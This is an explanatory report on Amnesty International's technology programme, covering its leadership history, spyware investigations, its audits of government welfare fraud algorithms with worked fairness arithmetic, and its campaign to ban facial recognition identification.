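# Amnesty Tech: who has led Amnesty International's technology and human rights programme, and what they have campaigned for

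## Who has directed Amnesty Tech since it began

Amnesty Tech is the part of Amnesty International that investigates and campaigns on technology and human rights. It belongs to the International Secretariat, Amnesty's central body for research and campaigns, and works on spyware, surveillance, social media companies and governments' use of AI. Amnesty lists "hackers, coders, data scientists and technologists" among the programme's staff, alongside researchers, lawyers and campaigners. The programme grew out of a single post that Amnesty created in 2012.

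At least four people have led Amnesty Tech. Sherif Elsayed-Ali was an early director, according to OpenGlobalRights' undated author biography, *Sherif Elsayed-Ali*. Tanya O'Carroll was director by mid-2020, as Baker reported in *The Journey of Amnesty Tech*, a case study from the non-profit The Engine Room. Rasha Abdul Rahim was quoted as co-director in March 2021 in Amnesty International UK's *Facebook's reported plans on Instagram for under-13s pose human rights threat* (2021). Damini Satija was later interim director, according to the ACLU's undated biography, *Damini Satija*, and was Programme Director by December 2025, according to Amnesty International's *Global* (2025).

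| Head | Title | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherif Elsayed-Ali | Director of Global Thematic Issues and Amnesty Tech | Until mid-2020 at the latest; start unknown | OpenGlobalRights, undated |
| Tanya O'Carroll | Director | In post June–July 2020 | Baker, from interviews in those months |
| Rasha Abdul Rahim | Co-Director | In post March 2021 | Amnesty International UK, March 2021 |
| Damini Satija | Interim Director | Before December 2025; start unknown | ACLU, undated |
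| Damini Satija | Programme Director | In post December 2025 | Amnesty International, December 2025 |

Satija is the likeliest holder of the post in December 2026, on evidence that is a year old.

### From one post to a programme

Baker starts the story with the Arab Spring, the uprisings of 2011 and 2012 across the Middle East and North Africa, which social media helped to spread. O'Carroll remembered "the immense hope of those days". In 2012 Amnesty hired her as Project Officer, Technology and Human Rights, its first post of the kind. Most of her colleagues still saw technology as a way to communicate, "a medium at best" in Elsayed-Ali's words. He and O'Carroll wanted Amnesty to treat it as a human rights issue in itself. So did Danna Ingleton, who worked on the physical protection of human rights defenders and had noticed that their safety had "a digital side".

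Their first official project was Panic Button, an app that turned an activist's phone into an alarm that notified trusted contacts in an emergency. It came out of a call Amnesty made to the public in late 2011 and early 2012 for ideas about technology that could help activists at risk. The app sent false alerts and never had enough resources, and in 2017 O'Carroll published an explanation of why Amnesty was retiring it. It was more useful inside Amnesty, because senior managers could understand an app and it gave O'Carroll the chance to present to them directly and move the conversation on to how technology was affecting research, monitoring and the threats activists faced.

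In 2013, Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass surveillance by the United States and other governments. Baker says the leaks played a "crucial catalytic role" in persuading Amnesty's leadership that it needed a dedicated team.

Biographies differ on who founded that team. RightsCon's *Sherif Elsayed-Ali*, a speaker profile from the digital rights conference, calls him the founder. Baker describes him as a co-founder, and Foxglove's *Tanya O’Carroll, Senior Fellow* describes O'Carroll as one too. The interviews suggest that the two founded it together. Alix Dunn, an informal adviser at the time, told Baker that O'Carroll was "the main fire" behind the internal campaign. Elsayed-Ali had been at Amnesty longer and could, as he put it, "push things through", and his seniority allowed the pair to propose a team. Nobody seems to call Ingleton a founder, although she was part of the discussions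 from early on.

It took about a year and a half to get Amnesty to commit 1.5 posts, made up of all of O'Carroll's time and half of Elsayed-Ali's as manager. A year later, a full-time management post and a researcher brought the team to three. The advocates had promised to be "budget neutral", using existing resources until they found money elsewhere. The first of that money came from Amnesty's German section, which paid for three positions, including one for a hacker in Berlin. In 2015 the team hosted a Ford-Mozilla fellow, a technologist whose presence O'Carroll called "a real gamechanger", partly because he was good at talking to management. Baker describes both the fellow and the Berlin hacker as the first technologist, so it is not clear who came first. The Ford Foundation then supported O'Carroll's plan to hire people who came from the regions where activists needed help, or at least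 knew them well. Baker gives no sums, but says the programme had several funders by 2020.

The team's work also changed. At first Amnesty wanted to train as many human rights defenders as possible in digital security, but it replaced that with long-term support for a few organisations. Through this work, the staff learned that their most important contribution was probably research into the attacks themselves, rather than training or mentoring. Their colleagues were hard to persuade. O'Carroll said most Amnesty researchers thought of surveillance as "a hazard of doing human rights work", not as a violation to document as they would an unlawful detention.

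In 2018 the team had enough outside money to launch a larger research programme. By the summer of 2020 it had 15 people in seven countries and was one of two flagship research programmes at the International Secretariat. Satija's ACLU biography lists a staff of 30, so the programme roughly doubled in size later.

### The handovers

Elsayed-Ali rose through policy roles at Amnesty, although he had studied engineering as well as international law at the American University in Cairo. According to RightsCon, he was global head of refugee and migrants' rights, then director of global issues. He later joined Element AI, an AI company, where he was director of partnerships and, according to OpenGlobalRights, director of AI for Climate. Neither biography is dated, and it is unclear which of the two Element AI roles came first. O'Carroll had taken over Amnesty Tech by the time Baker spoke to her in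 mid-2020, but the exact date is uncertain.

O'Carroll had by then spent eight years building the programme. As director, she led its campaign against large technology companies' business model of collecting personal data to sell targeted advertising. She also oversaw investigations into government spying and violence against women online. Since leaving, she has continued to work against that business model. Foxglove, a British legal campaign group, describes her as the coordinator of People vs Big Tech, a network of more than 100 organisations in the EU, and as the claimant in a lawsuit over Facebook's "surveillance advertising practices".

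It is harder to say when O'Carroll left. Amnesty International UK's *All resources*, the section's own list of publications, dates the Instagram statement to 19 March 2021, and Amnesty International Ireland (2021) published a version four days later. In both versions, Abdul Rahim is "Co-Director of Amnesty Tech", so somebody else shared the post, but Amnesty did not name that person. It is unlikely to have been Ingleton, who was already deputy director in Amnesty International's *Israeli spyware firm NSO must match words with action* (2019) and had the same title when she responded to a company report of 30 June 2021 in Amnesty International's *NSO Group’s new transparency report is “another missed opportunity”* (2021). The other co-director may have been O'Carroll, before she left, or somebody who took over with Abdul Rahim afterwards. It is also unclear whether Abdul Rahim went on to hold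 the post alone, when she gave it up, or what she did next.

Her route to the job is much better documented. She read languages at Cambridge and was taking a master's degree in international relations when she found work at Amnesty, as she told the Future of Life Institute in *Rasha Abdul Rahim*. She moved between several teams before she settled in arms control, where she dealt with armed drones and the trade in conventional weapons. The Forum on the Arms Trade's *Rasha Abdul Rahim* credits her with a central part in the campaign for the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty. That work led her to autonomous weapons, and from there to AI in general. She became a deputy director of Amnesty Tech and head of its AI and Big Data team. The Forum's biography includes an article of hers from 28 November 2019, so she and Ingleton were probably deputies at the same time. She had legal training too: GISWatch's *Rasha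 Abdul-Rahim* adds a graduate diploma in law. (Sources write the surname both with and without a hyphen.)

Ingleton is not recorded as a director, but she was in the programme's management for longer than some people who are. A human rights lawyer, she had worked with the Red Cross and the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, according to Responsible Data, a forum on the ethics of data in advocacy. She had also managed a programme at The Engine Room before becoming Amnesty's research and policy adviser on technology in London. She left in 2023 to become executive director of HURIDOCS, which builds tools that help activists document abuses. *HURIDOCS announces appointment of new Executive Director* (Reinsberg, 2023) gives her starting date as 1 July, and hers is the only departure from the leadership with a firm date.

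Satija is the only one of the four heads who came from government policy work. She had been a senior policy adviser at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the British government's expert body on data and AI, and the UK's policy expert on the Council of Europe's committee on AI and human rights. She joined Amnesty to set up the Algorithmic Accountability Lab, its team on automated systems in welfare. The ACLU and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Damini Satija* both still describe her as interim director. Neither page is dated, but the interim title probably came before the December 2025 title. Amnesty Tech is itself a programme, so "Programme Director at Amnesty Tech" most likely means its head. The month of her promotion and the identity of the person she replaced are unknown.

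### The teams and their leads

In 2020 the programme had three teams: Disrupting Surveillance, the Security Lab, and AI and Big Data. Ingleton managed Disrupting Surveillance, according to her Skoll Foundation biography, and Abdul Rahim managed AI and Big Data. Anna Bacciarelli had worked on AI in the programme's earlier years. The division of work has since changed. Satija's biographies add state use of AI, the accountability of social media companies, and the rights of children and young people online. Pat de Brún, a human rights lawyer, heads the work on companies. The conference profile *Pat de Brún* lists him as both Head of Big Tech Accountability and a deputy director of the programme. Ingleton and Abdul Rahim also ran teams while they were deputies.

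The Security Lab examines phones and computers for traces of spyware. Claudio Guarnieri headed it in 2020, and Donncha Ó Cearbhaill later succeeded him. Much of its early work concerned NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the spyware Pegasus. In 2018 somebody used NSO's spyware to target a member of Amnesty's staff, and over the next two years Amnesty reported attacks on two Moroccan activists, Maati Monjib and Abdessadak El Bouchattaoui, and on the journalist Omar Radi. Amnesty also went to court in Israel to have NSO's export licence revoked, and lost in July 2020. A year later, in the Pegasus Project, a consortium of news organisations investigated a leaked list of phone numbers. The reporters believed that NSO's government clients had selected the numbers as possible targets. A number on the list did not prove an attack, so the lab examined phones directly. Common Dreams (2021) reported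 that 37 of 67 phones had traces of Pegasus, 23 from successful infections and 14 from attempts. The phones belonged to activists, journalists and lawyers on the list, so the proportion cannot be extended to everybody else on it or to activists in general. But the findings refuted NSO's claim that its spyware left no trace. At the same time, Amnesty published a briefing on the whole industry, which it announced in *Scale of secretive cyber surveillance ‘an international human rights crisis’* (2021). In October 2023 the lab was a technical partner in a similar investigation, the Predator Files. According to the Amnesty International Security Lab's *Case study*, it reviewed internal records of the Intellexa alliance, a group of mostly European companies that had sold the spyware Predator to governments around the world.

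Michael Kleinman long led technology work at Amnesty International USA, a national section with its own staff, but he did not head the global programme. When Twitter laid off its human rights team in November 2022, he responded as director of the section's Silicon Valley Initiative, in a statement from Amnesty International USA (2022). Amnesty International USA's *Michael Kleinman* lists his title as Senior Director of Tech and Human Rights. His post is easy to confuse with the directorship of Amnesty Tech because their subjects overlapped (surveillance, content moderation, generative AI), and a news report that quotes "Amnesty's technology director" could mean either office. Kleinman had previously run a research firm that gathered data in countries affected by conflict.

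### What staff said stood in the way

The Amnesty employees Baker interviewed described a hierarchical organisation with seven regional offices and 70 country offices, in which it was hard to learn whose approval a project needed or how fast it could move. Even getting laptops was slow. Ramy Raoof, a technologist on the team, said that Amnesty "was not prepared to hire and manage technologists in that model". Guarnieri complained that the team still had to "carve our space" in an organisation "trying to get its head around what this tech stuff is".

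The team caused some of its own problems. It had not worked out what sort of person it needed, and some early recruits took a long time to settle, which delayed projects. It later looked for technologists who understood human rights and could tolerate bureaucracy, and for each one it tried to hire a researcher, lawyer or advocate who could explain the work to the rest of Amnesty. Regional and country offices were also reluctant at first, and the pandemic did more than persuasion to change that. When governments introduced contact-tracing apps, national sections began asking Amnesty Tech for advice, and the team had people who could analyse the apps. They found a flaw in Qatar's app that exposed the data of millions of people. They warned the authorities the night before the app was due to become compulsory, and the flaw was fixed within 24 hours.

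Amnesty's leadership is based largely in the Global North, while many of the people it serves live in the South. Staff said that this builds in ways of working that do not suit the places where the work happens. One response was to hire from the regions, though this changes who does the research more than who decides on it. Some also worried that Amnesty's size, history and connections could push smaller organisations out of the field. Baker points out that the same advantages made the programme possible. A well-known name helped it to raise money, and Amnesty attracts groups that would never follow a specialist laboratory.

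The case study cannot establish how much crowding out there has been. Seven of its eight interviewees worked or had worked for Amnesty, and the eighth had advised the founders. None represented a smaller group that might have lost a grant or a chance to be heard. Amnesty supported the research, and Ingleton, who advised the project, was then the programme's deputy director and had previously worked for the organisation that wrote the study. These ties make the complaints about bureaucracy more believable, since neither organisation had much reason to invent them. More caution is needed with the study's claims of success, including the claim that Amnesty's 2018 report *Toxic Twitter* led Twitter to change its policies.

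## Welfare algorithms and the Algorithmic Accountability Lab

Many governments use automated systems to check who is entitled to benefits and to choose which recipients to investigate for fraud. Amnesty Tech's Algorithmic Accountability Lab, which Satija set up, investigates these systems. Before the lab existed, Anna Bacciarelli started Amnesty's global programme on AI and algorithmic accountability, according to Human Rights Watch's *Anna Bacciarelli*. Amnesty had also published a report on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal in October 2021.

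The Lab probably dates from 2022. In *How We Did It*, an article for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, the Lab's staff say they led an inquiry in Denmark that began in May 2022. They describe the Lab as a seven-person team, as does an undated Amnesty International USA biography of Satija. Data scientists and human rights researchers work together in the Lab.

Likhita Banerji succeeded Satija as head of the Lab, most likely in the spring of 2024. re:publica's *Likhita Banerji*, a speaker profile for the Berlin conference of 27–29 May 2024, lists her as head. The Amnesty USA biography still lists Satija, and its photograph file also dates from May 2024. Satija probably became interim director of Amnesty Tech before the handover and held both posts for a while, since Gutu introduced her with both titles in *Algorithmic Accountability... and What That Means from a Human Rights Perspective*.

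The Lab objects first to the scale of fraud-detection systems. To find a small number of false claims, an authority combines the records of everyone who receives a benefit, and often of the people they live with. Amnesty calls this mass surveillance. Recipients can hardly refuse because they need the money, so they give up their privacy to exercise their right to social security. Under human rights law, a state may interfere with privacy only if the law provides for it, the aim is legitimate, and the measure is necessary and proportionate. Amnesty argues that these systems are neither necessary nor proportionate, and that a tool that does not work cannot be necessary.

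It also objects to who comes under suspicion. Many models flag people whose lives look unusual in a government database, which is more likely for people who are poor, disabled or from migrant families. In a statement from Amnesty International UK, Hellen Mukiri-Smith said the Danish system was "eroding individual privacy and undermining human dignity".

### The Danish investigation

Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), an authority created in 2012, pays out most Danish benefits. In 2021 it paid about DKK 241 billion (€32 billion) to about 2.4 million people. A company, ATP, administers the payments. UDK and ATP run a Joint Data Unit, which combines public registers on residence, citizenship, family, housing, income, tax, business ownership, cars, student grants and sickness benefits. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) also lists regional health data. Another unit asks foreign authorities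 about recipients' travel, property and benefits abroad. The law does not require anyone's consent and also covers members of a recipient's household.

UDK reportedly had about 60 models by 2019. Amnesty obtained redacted documents on four of them:

- "Really Single" looks for people who claim the higher child or pension payments for single people but may have a partner. It splits the data again and again on inputs such as income, length of residence and size of home. A record that separates from the rest after only a few splits is an outlier, so UDK does not need to supply examples of fraud.
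- "Model Abroad" looks for people who have emigrated and kept their benefits. It estimates their ties to other countries from citizenship, travel, property and bank accounts, and UDK gives priority to people with medium or strong ties outside the European Economic Area.
- "Fictitious Employment" looks for sham jobs behind parental leave claims. It learned from known frauds, but there were only 25 to 30 of them, all from 2016.
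- "Unusual sickness absence" groups patterns of sick leave to find odd ones. UDK redacted so much that its inputs remain unknown.

Amnesty began with published studies and with documents from Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that had already investigated UDK. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it held 34 interviews with officials, academics, journalists, recipients and others, as well as two focus groups with disabled people. It also sent freedom of information requests to UDK, the employment ministry, the data protection authority and four municipalities.

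UDK turned down a joint audit in February 2024 and later withheld the data. It said the data were too sensitive and that details of the models would help fraudsters. It also said that it held no demographic data on the people the models flagged, and that it overwrote old risk classifications. Amnesty therefore could not test any of the models for bias, and for most of them it found only a risk of discrimination. But the documents list citizenship as an input to Model Abroad, and Amnesty called this direct discrimination.

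The evidence on the Really Single model is indirect but plausible. Housing inputs weigh heavily in the model, and Amnesty cites a 2022 study of older people in Denmark which found that 3% of those from the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. These figures suggest that people from Turkey and Pakistan might stand out as outliers, but nobody has counted the people the model flagged.

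Much of the vivid testimony is not about algorithms. One disabled man said he and others felt they were "sitting at the end of the gun". The Lab's GIJN article presents this as a description of a fraud investigation, but in the full report he was talking about constant monitoring and reassessment by caseworkers. After another man's wife of 46 years moved to a nursing home, his municipality sent him a letter requiring him to confirm that they were not separated. Amnesty does not trace the letter to a model.

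UDK's own figures for 2023 are more useful:

| Control | Cases taken from the models | Investigations opened | Benefits stopped or reduced | Last figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single status (Really Single) | 412 | 292 | 135 | 33% |
| Unreported departure (Model Abroad) | 511 | 351 | 36 | 7% |
| Parental leave (includes Fictitious Employment) | 491 | 207 | 72 | 15% |

UDK warned that a case it opens in one year may close in another, so the percentages, which Amnesty International calculated, are approximate. But unless 2023 was unusual, most flags led to nothing. An official in Copenhagen's control unit said of the cases UDK sent that "more often than not there is no fraud". UDK's control team said that about 1,800 of its 5,000 to 6,000 cases a year came from the models and the rest from sources such as neighbours and other authorities. UDK gave no success rate for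 these other sources, so the models may be better or worse than them.

UDK rejected the main findings. It said that its use of data had a legal basis and that a caseworker reviewed every case before any action. It also said that citizenship had a low weight in Model Abroad, which selected only people with weak or no ties to Denmark and medium or strong ties elsewhere. A reply to the report in the files of Folketinget, the Danish parliament, adds that the Joint Data Unit does not use data on ethnicity or religion, and that citizenship is not sensitive personal data. The reply is probably right that data protection law does not list citizenship as sensitive, but this does not answer the charge of discrimination, because an authority can treat people unfairly on the basis of data that is not sensitive. A focus group participant had also mentioned private detectives in connection with insurance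 companies. The reply says, more convincingly, that the unit neither uses private detectives nor works with insurers.

### Investigations in other countries

The Dutch tax authorities' system for childcare benefits treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Foreign nationals received higher risk scores, which made them more likely to be investigated and to have their benefits suspended. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The government later withdrew the system and offered the victims a fixed sum in compensation.

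In Serbia the main problem was bad data. The Social Card law, in force since March 2022, created a registry combining official records to help decide who qualifies for social assistance. The A11 Initiative and other groups asked Amnesty to help investigate. A social worker explained that a very poor person might have several cars on record because they had sold them for scrap. Social workers used to know this, but the registry does not record it. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025), a guide for investigators, says the registry can amount to indirect discrimination against Roma, disabled people and women. The ministry replied that the law treated everyone alike and that the ministry was entitled to use accurate data.

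Amnesty's 2024 work on the Indian state of Telangana concerned entity resolution, the use of software to decide whether records in different databases belong to the same person. Poor applicants can lose their benefits if the software wrongly links them to somebody else's car or income. In Britain, Amnesty surveyed claimants for its 2025 research on the Department for Work and Pensions. Amnesty also points to a British analysis of more than 50 freedom of information requests to the department. Officials refused many of the requests, but over time the answers showed what several of the department's systems were for and who oversaw them.

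The clearest success came in Sweden, where an investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* found that the Social Insurance Agency's system disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. The data protection authority opened an inquiry that led to the system being shut down. The discrimination ombudsman also put out a call for a suitable case to bring.

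In October 2024 (Fortune, 2024), Amnesty and 14 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to order the family benefits agency, CNAF, to withdraw a risk score it uses to find overpayments. They say the score puts disabled people, single parents and the poor under suspicion. In its December 2025 toolkit, Amnesty reports no ruling in the French case and no shutdown in Denmark, Serbia, Telangana or Britain.

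### Why an accurate score can flag mostly innocent people

Suppose 100,000 people receive a benefit and 1% of them, or 1,000 people, are cheating. A model that correctly classifies 90% of the cheats and 90% of the honest recipients would flag 900 cheats. It would also flag 10% of the 99,000 honest recipients, or 9,900 people. Because honest recipients far outnumber cheats, only about 8% of the 10,800 people flagged would be cheating.

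If *p* is the share of recipients who cheat, *s* the share of cheats the model flags and *f* the share of honest people it flags, then the share of flagged people who are cheating is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When fraud is rare, most of the people flagged are honest.

The same numbers also support the authority's use of the list. Investigators would find about eight cheats per 100 cases by working from the list, compared with one per 100 by checking at random. The authority could also set a stricter threshold. If the model flagged only 1% of honest people and half of the cheats, about a third of the flags would be correct, but it would miss 500 cheats.

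To find out whether the errors fall more heavily on one group, compare the honest people in each. Suppose that 20,000 of the recipients belong to a minority and that fraud is equally common in both groups:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Honest recipients | 79,200 | 19,800 |
| Honest recipients flagged | 5,940 (7.5%) | 3,960 (20%) |
| All recipients flagged | 6,660 (8.3%) | 4,140 (20.7%) |
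| Share of flagged people who are cheating | 10.8% | 4.3% |

The model still classifies 90% of people correctly overall, but an honest member of the minority is more than two and a half times as likely to come under suspicion.

The last three rows correspond to three tests Amnesty International describes: equal false positive rates, demographic parity (equal shares flagged) and predictive parity (flags equally likely to be correct). This model fails all three. The tests can also conflict with each other. If fraud really is more common in one group, and a model finds the same share of fraudsters in both groups with equally reliable flags, it has to flag a larger share of that group's honest members. A similar conflict arose over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals more often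 than white defendants, and the tool's maker disputed the choice of measure. Amnesty also warns that a system can pass a fairness test and still discriminate.

Getting the data is harder than doing the arithmetic, because an authority usually learns the truth only about people it investigates. If it has investigated one group more in the past, its files will show more fraud there. To avoid this, it can check a random sample of recipients, without showing the investigators the scores, and compare the results with what the model would have done. For a gap as large as the one in the table, about 1,000 checks would probably be enough, which is about a fifth of the cases UDK handles in a year. The estimates would be 7.5% for the majority, give or take 2 points, and 20% for the minority, give or take 6. The drawback is that nearly all of the people in the sample would be innocent.

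### Repairing such systems or ending them

Governments have a reasonable case, because fraud costs money. Even the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, a critic of digital welfare, accepted this in 2019, but added that governments often exaggerate the problem. If 1% of UDK's payments in 2021 had been fraudulent (again, only an illustration), Denmark would have lost DKK 2.4 billion.

Human judgement is not obviously fairer either. Without the models, UDK would depend on tip-offs and referrals, and neighbours who send tip-offs can be prejudiced too. Amnesty International itself collected examples of bad decisions by people. One caseworker suggested that a double amputee's disability was temporary. A municipality concluded from Annette Hansen's Facebook posts that she lived with her boyfriend and told her to repay DKK 12,500. The National Appeals Board later overturned the decision.

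In Denmark, a flag only starts a review. In 2023, UDK's staff dropped between 29% and 58% of flagged cases, depending on the control, before opening an investigation. This review is a safeguard, but a weaker one if the authority suspends payments while it investigates, as in the Netherlands. Danish law also does not require authorities to tell people that an algorithm selected them, and people who don't know they were flagged will find it hard to challenge the decision.

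The decision to repair or end a system should depend mostly on evidence that UDK could produce but has not. UDK could compare each model with random checks, tip-offs and simpler tests, such as where a person pays tax. It could also run Model Abroad without citizenship data and publish how much money each model recovers. A model is worth repairing if it finds far more fraud than the alternatives, has similar error rates across groups and works nearly as well with fewer registers. If it works only because it uses citizenship or something close to it, UDK should end it. Model Abroad looks hardest to defend on the 2023 figures, although one emigrant who draws a pension for years may cost more than many smaller errors.

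Amnesty wants UDK to pause the system, stop the mass collection of data and keep citizenship out of risk scores. It also wants UDK to publish the system's inputs and test it for bias. At one point it says UDK must ensure that false positives do not occur, which no method, including human judgement, can achieve. Its objection to mass surveillance is stronger, because it would still apply if the system were more accurate. Even a perfectly fair model would need the records of millions of people, and the less fraud it finds, the harder it is to justify collecting them.

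### The toolkit

Amnesty wrote the December 2025 toolkit for journalists, campaigners and community groups who want to investigate public-sector algorithms. It advises them to rely on human rights law, which already binds states, rather than on AI ethics. It also advises them to focus on the experiences of affected people, study the politics around a system as well as its code, and plan from the start how the research will lead to change. Such planning suits a campaigning organisation, but it also means choosing a goal before gathering the evidence, which is another reason to want statistical tests.

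The work begins with finding out which systems exist and whether local groups want an investigation. Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in the early stages of one project. Amnesty provides a template but recommends splitting it into separate requests, since officials can refuse one that would take too long to answer. People can also ask an authority for the data it holds on them. Amnesty suggests checking any redactions in the documents received, because officials do not always apply them correctly.

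The tests investigators can run depend on the material they obtain. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports got the code, the trained model and the raw data for a welfare fraud score that the city used from 2017 to 2021. It tested the model directly and found discrimination by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood. In France it had the source code but not the agency's data, so it rebuilt the model and ran it on public demographic data and invented profiles. In Sweden it had only outcomes, which it could compare with those of a randomly selected group.

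All three examples come from Lighthouse Reports. In Denmark, Amnesty had neither the code nor outcomes by demographic group, so it could not use any of these methods itself. The toolkit partly addresses that problem by explaining how to build a case from interviews, legal analysis and public records when an authority refuses access. Even a request for information can alert a hostile government, and Amnesty advises people to stop an investigation if the risk of harm is too high and they cannot reduce it.

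## Facial recognition and the EU AI Act

Amnesty wants governments to ban any facial recognition system that identifies people by comparing their faces with a database. This is a much stronger position than it held in 2018, and it goes further than Amnesty's request that Denmark pause its welfare models and test them for bias.

### From safeguards to a ban

The Toronto Declaration is a statement on discrimination by machine learning systems, software that learns patterns from data. Amnesty wrote it with Access Now, a digital rights group. Bacciarelli and Joe Westby led the drafting for Amnesty, according to the Toronto Declaration's *Authors*. On 15 May 2018 more than 30 people, including a Facebook policy manager, edited the text at the Toronto offices of Element AI, the company Elsayed-Ali later joined. Access Now (2018) announced the declaration at the RightsCon conference the next day.

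Amnesty International's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018) mostly sets conditions. Governments should check a system for discrimination before they buy or use it, keep auditing it, and tell the public where they use it. In high-risk settings they should avoid "black box" systems that nobody can properly scrutinise. They must also "refrain altogether" from using tools that discriminate. But the declaration does not prohibit any specific technology, so a facial recognition system that passed its audits could in principle be acceptable.

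In June 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, Amnesty International (2020) called for a ban on the use, development, production, sale and export of facial recognition for mass surveillance by police and other state agencies. Amnesty's *As global protests continue, facial recognition technology must be banned* quotes Kleinman, from its American section. Bacciarelli had led the research, and Human Rights Watch credits her with evidence and analysis that led to the call.

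Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher on AI and human rights, then became the main spokesman for Ban the Scan, the campaign Amnesty launched in January 2021. Its New York partners included civil liberties groups and a state senator, according to Scoop's *Ban dangerous facial recognition technology that amplifies racist policing*. That June, Amnesty helped six other organisations draft a global call for a ban, which Access Now published with the support of more than 175 groups and individuals. The proposed ban covered private companies as well as governments. Mher Hakobyan, Amnesty's advocacy adviser on AI regulation, argued for a ban in the EU.

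### The argument for a ban

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a set of measurements and scores how closely they resemble those of another face. If the score passes a threshold, the software reports a match. A passport gate compares a traveller with one photograph, and Amnesty's campaign leaves that use alone. Its target is identification, in which the software compares a face with many others. The argument, which Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) sets out most fully, runs roughly as follows:

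1. To find one person in a public place, the authorities have to scan everybody who passes the camera.
2. Scanning interferes with privacy, even in a street or a station. The UN's human rights office took this view of government monitoring of public spaces in 2018.
3. As with welfare data, any interference with privacy must be necessary and proportionate.
4. Collecting facial data from people whom nobody suspects of a crime is indiscriminate mass surveillance, which is never proportionate.
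5. Safeguards cannot solve this problem, because the scanning itself violates people's rights. Governments should therefore ban it.

Amnesty adds that many people join protests only because they are anonymous in a crowd. If they think the police can identify them later, they may stay at home, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

Amnesty's other objections would apply even if the software made no mistakes, but it also complains that the software misidentifies some groups more often than others. It cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found more false matches for women and African Americans, especially African American women. By the time Amnesty published *Ban The Scan Hyderabad*, two Black men in Detroit had filed claims of false arrest.

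Small error rates matter because the software makes so many comparisons. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If the police use a watchlist of 10,000 people, a passer-by who is not on it has about a 1% chance of a false match, and 100,000 such passers-by would set off about 1,000 false alerts. For an error rate *f* and a watchlist of *n* people, the chance is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, provided the errors are independent. If *f* were ten times higher for one group, members of that group who are not on the list would face almost ten times the risk. The police can reduce false alerts by using a shorter list or a stricter threshold, but a stricter threshold also misses more of the people they want to find.

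Better software would therefore resolve much of the complaint about accuracy. Some of Amnesty's evidence for that complaint is also weak. To support its warning about false identification, the Hyderabad page cites a 2018 study of software that classified people by gender, which is a different task from identifying them. The page also repeats a 2018 report that the Delhi police's system was accurate only 2% of the time, which is little guide to the accuracy of current products.

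But better software would not resolve the objection to mass identification. Amnesty pointed out in 2020 that more accurate recognition of Black people might simply mean more surveillance of them. Researchers at Georgetown University had found that Black people were overrepresented on American police watchlists, so they would be more exposed to searches even if error rates were equal.

Most of the disagreement is over the word "never" in the fourth premise. Proportionality usually means weighing a particular harm against a particular benefit, and Amnesty rules out that weighing in advance. The UN experts Amnesty cites are more cautious. David Kaye called for a moratorium on surveillance technology, and Tendayi Achiume wrote that bans on some technologies might be necessary until states could reduce the risks.

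The premise also describes live scanning of a crowd well, but it is less convincing when detectives compare a crime-scene image of a suspect with a database of people the police have previously arrested. The detectives suspect the person in the image, though not the thousands of people whose faces they search. Amnesty calls both uses mass surveillance.

### New York, Hyderabad and Hebron

The New York police used facial recognition in 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019, and refused to tell Amnesty where or why. Amnesty responded by having volunteers count cameras at intersections using Google Street View images. They tagged each camera and noted what it was attached to. Three people assessed every intersection, and Amnesty took the median of their counts to limit the effect of individual mistakes. It assumed that cameras on buildings were private and most of those on poles were public.

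Amnesty International's *Surveillance city* (2021) reported that the volunteers found 15,280 cameras in Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx in the first three weeks. *Inside the NYPD's Surveillance Machine* gives the final total for the whole city as more than 25,500. In the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, areas with a higher proportion of non-white residents had a higher concentration of cameras, as El-Bawab and Alfonseca reported for ABC News in *More facial recognition technology reported in non-white areas of NYC* (2022). Areas with more "stop-and-frisk", in which the police stop and search people in the street, were also more exposed to cameras. Somebody walking from the nearest subway station to a 2020 protest in Washington Square Park would have been in range of police cameras for nearly the whole route.

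These figures describe where the police could use facial recognition, not where they did. The total includes private cameras, whose footage the police may not have. Amnesty also lacked the specifications of the police cameras, so it modelled a commercial one. Its estimate of how far away such a camera could capture a usable image of a face fell from 200 metres in 2021 to about 120 in the final analysis. The link with race is good evidence of unequal exposure in three boroughs, but it does not explain why the cameras are there. Busy streets and local crime rates could also matter.

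Police officers came to the apartment of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist, after he allegedly shouted into an officer's ear at a protest. They could not produce a search warrant. In 2021 Amnesty thought it likely that the police had used facial recognition to find him, and in a later account it presents this as established.

Amnesty worked with the Internet Freedom Foundation and Article 19 in Hyderabad and published the results in *India* in November 2021. The city was building a command centre that could reportedly process data from up to 600,000 cameras at once. Volunteers mapped the visible outdoor cameras in two neighbourhoods, and the researchers estimated the area in view using police documents that implied a camera range of at least 30 metres.

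| Neighbourhood | Area surveyed | Area in view of a camera | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kala Pathar | 988,124 m² | 530,864 m² | 53.7% |
| Kishan Bagh | 764,208 m² | 513,683 m² | 67.2% |

Amnesty International gives the share for Kishan Bagh as 62.7%, but the areas it reports give 67.2%, so it probably swapped two digits. Whichever figure is right, two neighbourhoods cannot represent the whole city. The researchers also collected dozens of videos that appear to show police officers photographing people in the street with tablets. They suspected that the tablets had facial recognition software but did not confirm it. Amnesty wrote to five suppliers, and only Innefu Labs replied, saying that its customers had no obligation to follow a vendor's terms.

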